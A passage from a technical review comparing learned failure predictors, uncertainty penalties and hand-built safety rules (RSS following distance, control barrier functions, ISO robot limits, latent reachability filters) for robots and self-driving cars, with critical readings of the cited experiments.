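The table of risk terms leaves out how often the robot reached its goal. Wang did record this elsewhere for planning without a risk term, where the robot reached the goal in 70% to 80% of episodes with three of the four world models. The omission matters most for the distance signal, because its penalty keeps falling as clearance grows, however far away the obstacle already is. Suppose one plan ends two metres closer to the goal than another but passes an obstacle at 1.0 metre instead of 1.5. At λ = 5, the lost clearance adds a penalty of 2.5, which outweighs the 2.0 gained from progress, so the planner takes the slower plan even though a metre is plenty of room. A robot that stays in open space would have a very low collision rate, like Chen and Nan's simulated arm when it never completed its task.

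The distance signal's perfect AUC is unsurprising. In this simulator, a collision occurs when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle's edge, so the shortest distance to an obstacle separates collisions from non-collisions almost by definition. The planner also gets help that a real robot would lack, because the program computes the distance by taking the obstacles' current positions from a map and working out what the lidar would read at each predicted position of the robot. This calculation assumes that the obstacles stay still. In the paper's settings, a plan covers ten seconds, in which a moving obstacle can travel six metres, but the planner replans with updated positions after every step. The 1% is therefore evidence for replanning often with good knowledge of nearby obstacles, which a robot with a camera in a crowded kitchen may not have.

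The predictor's stated inputs seem too limited to explain its score. They are the robot's position, heading and velocities, and the three numbers of the action. None of these gives the positions of the obstacles, which change randomly from episode to episode, so a robot about to hit something and a robot in open space can have the same inputs. The predictor could learn that fast driving is riskier or that the area around the start is clear, but this can hardly produce an AUC of 0.97.

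The network may also have received the lidar readings, and the paper may have left this out. The released code should show whether it did. If the paper's description is correct, the predictor may have halved collisions by making the robot slower or more cautious everywhere, which the missing goal figures would show. Until someone checks the code, the 14% is weak evidence that a model trained on past collisions learned to recognise obstacles.

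The reported amounts of data are also inconsistent. Wang trained the world models on 200 episodes and about 57,000 steps, but 200 episodes of at most 200 steps contain no more than 40,000. The paper's other data sets also have too many steps for their number of episodes, for example about 7,000 steps from 25 episodes. Some episodes may have been longer than stated. More importantly, the paper does not report how many collisions were among the predictor's 50,000 training steps.

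### Which prediction errors harm a plan

Wang also compared four world models with no risk term in the cost.

| World model | Prediction error after ten steps | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (RSSM) | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Three models averaged | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula plus learned correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Fully learned | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

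The recurrent network had half the error of the fully learned model but planned about equally well. Training the fully learned model on sixteen times as much data cut its error by a factor of 3.4, but its collision rate stayed at 14% to 16%. Wang concludes that a better world model does not make the robot safer here.

That conclusion partly follows from the set-up. Without a risk term, the cost function ignores obstacles, so even perfect predictions of their movement would do little to make the planner avoid them. The equivalence test is also lenient. It treats two models as equal if their average rewards differ by less than 1.0, and a collision scores 10 points less than reaching the goal. Nearly one episode in ten could therefore end in a collision instead of at the goal without the models counting as different. For the physics-based and recurrent models, the published confidence intervals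 give p ≈ 0.11 if the episodes are independent, while Wang reports 0.042.

The 26% baseline for the risk terms matches none of these four rates, and the paper does not name the world model used for it. With three of the world models, the robot collided in 12% to 18% of episodes without any risk term, about as often as with the learned predictor. Changing the world model could therefore have reduced collisions as much as adding the predictor.

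The broader idea that some prediction errors matter far more than others has better support. A planner only has to rank plans correctly, so it still picks the best one if a world model predicts that every plan will end one metre too far from the goal. An error that affects only some plans can change which one it picks. Wang tried to train a world model to rank plans correctly, using their true scores in the simulator. The action the model ranked highest still differed from the best one 94% of the time, which Wang attributes to obstacle movements that the robot cannot observe.

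Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested the idea more directly in a small grid world. An agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, while a coloured light and some drifting objects have no effect on the task. They added noise to a perfect world model, either mostly to the parts that affect the task or only to the parts that don't. With two models whose total errors were within 1% of each other, the agent reached the goal in 37% and 97% of episodes. Across 48 such models, error on the task-relevant parts predicted success almost perfectly (a rank correlation of −0.98), while total error predicted it poorly (−0.32).

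The measure worked much less well on seven models that the researchers had trained from data, where neither kind of error gave a reliable ranking. The researchers also trained a separate model on purely random behaviour, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The model's average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key meant carrying it, so the planner treated the goal as unreachable and failed every time. Collisions are also rare events, and a world model may predict them wrongly even when its average error is low. Nobody has shown yet how far these results apply to models that predict camera images.

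### Uncertainty penalties that helped real robots

The uncertainty penalty comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings. The policy is trained only inside a world model, with no trials in the real world. If the world model wrongly predicts that an odd leg movement makes the robot glide forward at great speed, the policy will learn that movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the purpose of such penalties as keeping the model from falsely predicting high rewards in unfamiliar regions.

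Yu and colleagues replace the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is an estimate of the world model's error. The argument for it has three steps:

1. The predicted total reward differs from the true one only because the world model predicts wrong next states, and each wrong state changes the value of what follows.
2. If u is never smaller than the model's error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward, the penalties add up to at least the whole difference.
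3. The penalised total is therefore a lower bound on the true total, and a policy with a high penalised total must do at least that well.

For example, suppose a bold policy has a predicted reward of 120 and penalties of 80, and a cautious one has a predicted reward of 100 and penalties of 30. Subtracting the penalties gives conservative estimates of 40 for the bold policy and 70 for the cautious one, so training favours the cautious one.

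In practice, nobody has a u that is certain to exceed the error. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any of their world models predicts for its own output, and they acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. Wang instead uses disagreement between models. On 11 of 12 simulated data sets, training with the penalty gave a higher average score than the same kind of training without it, though many of the scores varied widely between runs. The gap was largest when a four-legged body that had only run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, where the average score was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

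*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the method to two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The world model makes five predictions of each next observation, and u is the variance between them. Over long predictions, u rose and fell with the actual error. Policies trained with too small a penalty did well in the world model but badly outside it, while too large a penalty often left the robot standing still. In simulated walking tasks, training without the penalty led to collisions and falls.

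This does not contradict Wang, because the penalty serves a different purpose. Li and colleagues' reward already penalises danger, since it falls when a knee touches something or the body tilts. The uncertainty penalty keeps the policy from relying on predictions that wrongly leave out those reductions. Wang's cost function has no term for danger, so the lower bound on reward would cover only progress towards the goal, however good the estimate of u. Li and colleagues also apply the penalty while the policy trains, whereas Wang's planner applies it to every choice the robot makes.

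Wang does not report the obvious experiment of giving the planner a distance or collision term and then adding the uncertainty penalty. The test also did not include disagreement between several failure predictors, the signal that made Kahn and colleagues' robots slow down in unfamiliar places.

### Checking a signal against outcomes

Wang turns the results into a procedure for deciding whether a risk signal is fit for use:

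1. Measure the signal's correlation with recorded outcomes, or its AUC if the outcome is yes or no, on data kept aside for the purpose.
2. Reject the signal if the correlation is below 0.3 in size or the AUC is below 0.65.
3. Use the smallest λ that meets the safety target.
4. Keep measuring the AUC in operation, and switch to a more direct measurement if it gets worse.

Step 1 takes little work and would have ruled out dynamics uncertainty before it reached the planner, so engineers who take a safety signal from another field or another robot have good reason to do it. The thresholds are harder to defend, because Wang gives no derivation for them and the only evidence that AUC predicts usefulness is that it ranked three signals in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

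The correlation threshold could also reject good predictors. In the earlier example, there is one failure in 10,000 steps, and the predictor catches 95% of failures and flags 1% of safe steps. Its AUC is 0.97, but its correlation with failure is only 0.09 because nearly all of its alarms are false. For rare failures, the check should use AUC instead of correlation.

A high AUC does not guarantee a useful signal. A predictor that only detects crowded places may have a high AUC across all recorded states, because most collisions happen in those places. But from any one position it gives all 50 plans the same score, so it has no effect on which plan the robot chooses. A better check would compare plans that start from the same state, especially those the planner is likely to choose.

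*CARE-WM* (2026) suggests that this is a much harder test. The paper measures how often, among the four plans that a world model ranks best from a given start, a plan that fails has a lower predicted cost than one that succeeds. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 37.5% on one simulated task (106 starts) and 51.3% on another (39 starts). Those costs came from a world model, not a failure predictor, but a planner makes its final choice among closely matched plans like these.

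The AUC in step 1 also comes from the old recordings, but the planner will favor plans whose risk the signal underestimates. Engineers should therefore run the planner with the signal in simulation before relying on it, and count both collisions and completed tasks.

Wang argues that the same lessons hold for language models. In this analogy, a model's uncertainty about its next word corresponds to dynamics uncertainty, a harmful or false answer corresponds to a collision, a unit test or other automatic check corresponds to the lidar, and a reward model trained on labelled answers corresponds to the failure predictor. Checking a reward signal against real outcomes is sensible advice for language models too, but Wang ran no experiment with one, and the claim that the navigation results make these principles "structurally necessary" goes well beyond the evidence. The analogy is weakest for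 the lidar, which did so well because it measures distance, and distance defines a collision. No comparable measurement defines a harmful answer, and a unit test covers only the cases its writer thought of.

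## Where hand-built safety margins do better and where they do worse

In Wang's simulation, a penalty on minimum distance cut collisions to 1%, compared with 14% for the learned predictor. But distance alone doesn't account for speed. A half-metre gap that is enough for a robot moving slowly past a wall is far too small for a car driving towards one. Engineers have therefore written rules that also cover speed, braking and response time.

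### Stopping distance and following distance

Stopping distance is the distance a vehicle covers before its brakes act plus the distance it needs to brake:

d = v · ρ + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, ρ the response time and b the braking deceleration. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If it always has at least that much clear road ahead, it can stop before any stationary obstacle. In traffic the rule is stricter than necessary, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop.

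Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, subtract that distance. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and call their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The smallest safe gap behind another car is

d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. During the response time the rear car may accelerate by up to a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max.

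Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops within 25 metres.
4. The gap has to be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

Time-to-collision (TTC) gives no warning when one car follows another at the same speed, even if the gap is only ten metres. RSS can classify that gap as dangerous, but whether it does depends heavily on the assumed values.

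| Change to the example | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Rear car brakes by only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 73.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has to brake by at least b_min once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. If it starts with a safe gap, it gets through each dangerous moment without a collision and ends up either at a safe distance or stopped, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. The car can work out its response to every other vehicle separately and follow the strictest, which limits the computation needed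 in heavy traffic. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and one requires a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

No rule can prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot stop other cars from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that a car obeying RSS will not cause a crash. Even that promise fails if an assumption is wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rule assumed a maximum of 8, the gap in the example is five metres too short, and a rear car that does only what the rule requires could hit the front car at about 6 m/s.

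Safety margins that assume the worst about other drivers reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every driver assumed the car ahead could stop instantly, a lane of five-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s would carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values used to set the margins, with different values for wet or icy roads.

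### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a safety measure may shrink. Engineers choose a measure h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and the controller may only use commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a person minus one metre, and α is 1 per second. At four metres, h is 3 metres, so the robot may approach at up to αh, or 3 m/s. At 1.5 metres it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at one metre it may not approach at all. If a policy proposes a faster approach, the controller searches for the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

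The robot has to be physically able to follow the rule. When h is 2, the highest allowed approach speed is 2 m/s, and a robot moving at that speed has to slow down at 2 m/s² to stay within the limit. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it will soon exceed the limit. Engineers can choose a smaller α, so that the robot slows down earlier, or build the braking distance into h.

| Rule | What the machine must know | Guarantee if that knowledge is right |
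|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Its own speed, response time and braking, and the clear distance ahead | It stops before any stationary obstacle |
| RSS following distance | The same, plus the front car's speed and hardest braking | It does not hit the front car from behind |
| Control barrier function | The measure h, and how its commands and other objects' movements change h | h never drops below zero, as long as a permitted command exists |

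### Robots that work next to people

Safety standards for robots also rely on written limits. Römer and colleagues take two kinds of rule for their experiments from ISO/TS 15066:2016, an international technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Speed and separation monitoring permits no contact, so the robot has to be at a complete stop whenever a collision could occur. Power and force limiting permits contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below the level that causes pain or injury. Anyone building a robot today would have to check these rules against later revisions.

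The experiments limit energy to 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap and 0.001 joules for an eye. For a robot part with an effective mass of five kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 33, 7 and 2 centimetres per second. A single minimum distance could not account for these differences.

To enforce the limits, Römer and colleagues check each stretch of motion, plus a full stop at the end of it, against every position the person could reach in that time. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The proof requires known bounds on how fast people move and how wrong the sensors can be.

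In tests on a real robot arm, two learned policies sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. With the filter, the arm completed 80% of runs and never broke a limit. Without it, the arm completed 79% but broke a limit in every run. The filter therefore had little effect on how many runs the arm completed. The test does not show how many injuries the filter prevented, because it counted broken limits, which the filter was built to prevent.

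Task completion depended heavily on how the rule intervened. In the sorting task, the arm finished 80% of its 30 runs when the filter slowed or stopped it along its intended path, and 43% when a control barrier function pushed it away from the person. The gap was larger in the simulated tasks.

### Tall grass and rough ground

Measurements of shape and distance reveal little about what an object is made of. *BADGR* compared a robot that planned from camera images using a learned predictor with a system that avoided obstacles using a 2D lidar scan. Each drove to a goal in town 25 times, from five starting points.

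| Planner | Reached the goal | Average bumpiness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, avoiding collisions and bumps | 25 of 25 | 8.7 |
| Learned, avoiding collisions only | 25 of 25 | 15.0 |
| Lidar | 25 of 25 | 13.3 |
| Straight towards the goal | 5 of 25 | not measured |

The courses were hard enough to stop a robot that ignored obstacles, but the predictor and the lidar rule both completed every course. In town, the predictor's collision labels came from the lidar. The predictor's advantage was a smoother ride, which came from a separate prediction of bumps. Without that prediction, the predictor's route was slightly rougher than the lidar rule's.

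Off-road, the lidar system almost never crashed or got stuck, but it sometimes would not move in tall grass. The learned planner had driven through grass during training and almost always reached the goal, 1.2 times as fast on average. The builders concede that a detailed 3D lidar could in principle tell a path from a lawn, but say that better measurements of shape would not solve the problem completely, because tall grass registers as rougher than gravel on lidar yet gives a smoother ride.

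The lidar rule needed no training data, while the learned planner kept crashing in one new area until it was trained on three more hours of driving there. The planner worked without extra data in three other new places, including a forest and a group of buildings, though again only among stationary obstacles.

### Predicting crashes from ordinary driving

Time-to-collision (TTC) assumes that everyone keeps their speed and direction, which drivers near a junction rarely do. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) replaces that assumption with a model that learns the usual spread of gaps drivers leave in each situation, such as a given pair of speeds and directions. The model scores unusually small gaps as risky. If only 8% of drivers in some situation leave less than ten metres, a ten-metre gap scores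 0.92.

The model learns from normal driving, so it needs no crash records and does not predict failures. It can also rate driving as dangerous just because it is unusual, and it will score close following as safe on a road where that is common, no matter how little time drivers have to brake.

A later version, *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), claims consistently more accurate and earlier warnings than existing measures when cars follow, merge or turn. A separate test only partly supports this claim. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 100 cars, with 180 clips that lead to a crash or near-crash and 129 of ordinary driving. They also trained their own score on the outcomes.

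| Score | Safe clips flagged | Correct alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC in two dimensions | 19.9% | 65.4% | 3.29 s |
| Time between two road users passing the same point | 16.0% | 98.1% | 2.94 s |
| Evasive deceleration needed | 16.1% | 97.3% | 3.45 s |
| Jiao and colleagues' score | 17.2% | 97.2% | 3.49 s |
| Li and colleagues' score | 2.9% | 99.4% | 4.32 s |

"Safe clips flagged" is an average over all alarm thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous clips. "Correct alarms" is the highest share of correct alarms at any of those thresholds. The warning times come from thresholds where at least 90% of alarms were correct.

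TTC's 65.4% is not far above the 58% that an alarm on all 309 clips would score, and it does not fit the column beside it. If TTC flags about 20% of the 129 safe clips on average, at least 86% of its alarms should be right at the best threshold, unless the test contained many more safe clips than the paper lists. When only 80% of dangerous clips had to be caught, 99.3% of TTC's alarms were right, slightly more than for Jiao and colleagues' score. The safest reading is that learning from normal driving did about as well as the better hand-built measures, and that learning from crashes and near-crashes did clearly better.

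Li and colleagues did not need a risk value for every moment. They trained a network on pairs, using the formula

P(first is riskier) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the network's scores for two moments. A moment closer to a crash should score higher than an earlier one, and any moment from a dangerous clip higher than one from a safe clip. They also altered recorded moments, for instance by shrinking the gap or raising the closing speed, and required a higher score for the altered version. A further term in the training fixes the score at the moment of impact to a high reference value.

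The test may make the network look better than it is. Li and colleagues left out safe clips in which anyone braked harder than 1.5 m/s², which removes the ordinary hard braking most likely to cause false alarms. Dangerous clips start at least 4.5 seconds before the event, so an average warning of 4.32 seconds suggests that many alarms came near the start of a clip. The network may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of clip apart. Li and colleagues report that its advantage also held for crashes from a second, larger driving study not used in training, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

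None of the scores in the table is a crash probability. Statisticians can estimate one from a hand-built measure by recording how often the TTC drops below two seconds, one second and half a second, then extending the trend to zero, where a collision occurs. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work that did this with TTC values from self-driving cars' sensors on six main-road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method needs data on many near misses but few crashes. However, it estimates the risk on a stretch of road and does not provide a limit a car could use to control its next move.

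### Hazards that nobody can write down

A robot can't use a simple distance to judge whether a bag of sweets is about to spill, because the sweets are hidden and the bag is soft. By the time a camera can see the spill, it is too late to prevent it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a classifier that learns what a failure looks like and a world model to work out when one has become unavoidable.

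The world model condenses camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how an action changes it. The classifier returns a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is already a failure. A further network learns a value V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the predicted next state and E the average over possible predictions. V is roughly the worst score the robot will meet if it does its best from now on.

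Suppose an arm holds an open bag by its closed end and ℓ is 0.6. The next value is −0.5 if the arm keeps pulling up and 0.4 if it lowers the bag. V is the larger of these, 0.4, so the arm can still prevent a spill. After another sharp pull, ℓ is 0.2 because nothing has fallen out yet, but even the best action now leads to a value of −0.3. V is therefore −0.3, and a spill is certain according to the model.

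A safety critic estimates the risk under a particular policy, whereas V assumes the best possible actions. The same V-based filter can therefore guard any policy or a human operator. For each proposed action, the filter predicts the next state and allows the action if V for that state is above a limit. Otherwise, a safety policy acts. The limit would be zero if the networks were perfect, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.3 or 0.4.

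The first test used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. Using images, the filter kept the car safe for 240 of the 250 starting points from which escape was possible. A version that used exact positions kept it safe for 246. When the world model was trained without any right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

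In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule about keeping a minimum distance from them would have been useless.

| Filter, 50 trials each | Lifted safely | Red block toppled | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
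| Safety critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The drop from 18 toppled trials to ten could be chance (p ≈ 0.08). The comparison with the stricter critic is more informative, because toppling was about equally common in both, but the arm with the critic hardly ever finished. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen.

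For the real bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and marked the spills by hand. They then trained a deliberately bad policy on lifts of a sealed bag. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four of 15 with it, and three of those four runs lost only one sweet each. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

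The filter also worked with bags of the same sweets in other colours, and when a black cloth covered the wooden table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the images looked similar enough for the classifier to work, but that the world model had not learned how the new bags move. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include failures. They also acknowledge that errors in the learned parts leave the method without a formal guarantee.

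### What an inspector can check

| | Hand-built rule | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Measured distances, speeds and physical limits | Anything recorded, including raw images |
| Guarantee | Proof, if the assumptions hold | At best statistical, for conditions like those in the data |
| False alarms | Harmless things that break the rule, such as grass | Harmless things that resemble past failures |
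| Unfamiliar cases | Still applies if the sensors measure the right quantities | Can be wrong without warning |
| Audit | Read the rule and test its assumptions | Test on new data, again after each retraining |

The two kinds of guarantee differ most for rare disasters. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal accident per million hours. A self-driving system with the same rate has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours of testing without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that society will demand no more than one fatal accident per billion hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. Any change to the planning software would require repeating all of that driving.

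A rule avoids this burden for the part of the system it covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the RSS rule for following and braking prevents collisions. The method then converts the proven model into Python code while preserving the proof, and produces monitors that report when a simulated car departs from the model. An inspector can therefore check the logic once and concentrate on the values used in the rule.

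Those numbers still need evidence. The proof does not establish how hard the car in front can brake, whether the road is wet or whether the camera has detected a motorcycle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that perception needs testing on data, though they argue engineers can do this offline because the car's actions do not change the recordings. The contrast between proof and statistics is therefore smaller for a whole car than for its planning rule.

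### A rule as the floor

Engineers can use the rule to decide which plans are allowed and the predictor to choose among them. The planner discards every candidate plan that breaks the rule, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest d(τ) + λ · R(τ). In the RSS example, a car could follow at 30, 45 or 60 metres. The rule removes the 30-metre plan, even if the predictor rates it as safe. If the predictor detects that the driver in front is weaving, the added risk can make the planner choose 60 metres instead of 45.

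The hand-built rule is useful as a floor because planners tend to pick plans whose risk the predictor underestimates, and those plans still have to pass the rule. The predictor can also be allowed to tighten the rule, but not to loosen it. If it detects a wet road and lowers the car's assumed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum gap grows from 40.4 to 58.8 metres. If it fails to detect the water, the gap stays at 40.4 metres, as it would with the rule alone.

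Letting either the hand-built rule or the learned predictor reject a plan reduces missed dangers but adds false alarms. Suppose the rule misses 10% of dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones, while the predictor misses 20% and wrongly rejects 2%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 2% and wrongly reject about 3%. Errors are rarely independent when both systems use the same sensor. If the camera fails to detect a pedestrian, the rule's distance calculation leaves that person out, and the predictor may miss the danger too. A rule that runs on lidar therefore adds more protection to a camera-based predictor than one that runs on the same images.

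Using a hand-built rule as a floor that the predictor can't override also keeps the rule's false alarms. If the robot in *BADGR* always had to obey its lidar rule, it would still be stuck in the meadow, whatever its predictor had learned about grass. Letting the predictor override the rule would free the robot, but the safety guarantee would then depend on the predictor. One compromise is to keep the floor for things the robot must never hit, such as people, and leave grass and kerbs to the predictor. That requires a reliable way to tell them apart, which is usually another learned model. Richter and Roy's system instead uses its learned predictor in familiar scenes and switches to a hand-designed controller in unfamiliar ones.

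Experiments have tested parts of such designs. Römer and colleagues' filter shows that a strict rule can constrain a learned policy without ruining its performance on the task, but that policy imitates demonstrations and does not predict failure. Chen and Nan's check, which greatly reduced a simulated arm's collisions, uses its learned critic only when the arm moves towards the nearest obstacle. This hand-built condition limits when the critic can intervene, which is the opposite of what a floor does. Neither experiment compared a rule alone, a predictor alone and the two together on the same machine.

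Hand-built knowledge can also enter during training. The driving scores in Hydra-MDP come from written rules, and Li and colleagues' altered moments teach a network that a smaller gap is riskier even where the crash data are thin. They also propose a version that learns how much weight to give several existing measures, two of them hand-built:

R = w₁ · S(α₁ · f₁ + β₁) + w₂ · S(α₂ · f₂ + β₂) + w₃ · S(α₃ · f₃ + β₃)

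Each f is one measure, S maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the other numbers. An inspector can read from the weights how much each measure contributes, which is much harder with a large network. But a good value on one measure can offset a bad value on another, so the score doesn't guarantee a fixed minimum gap.
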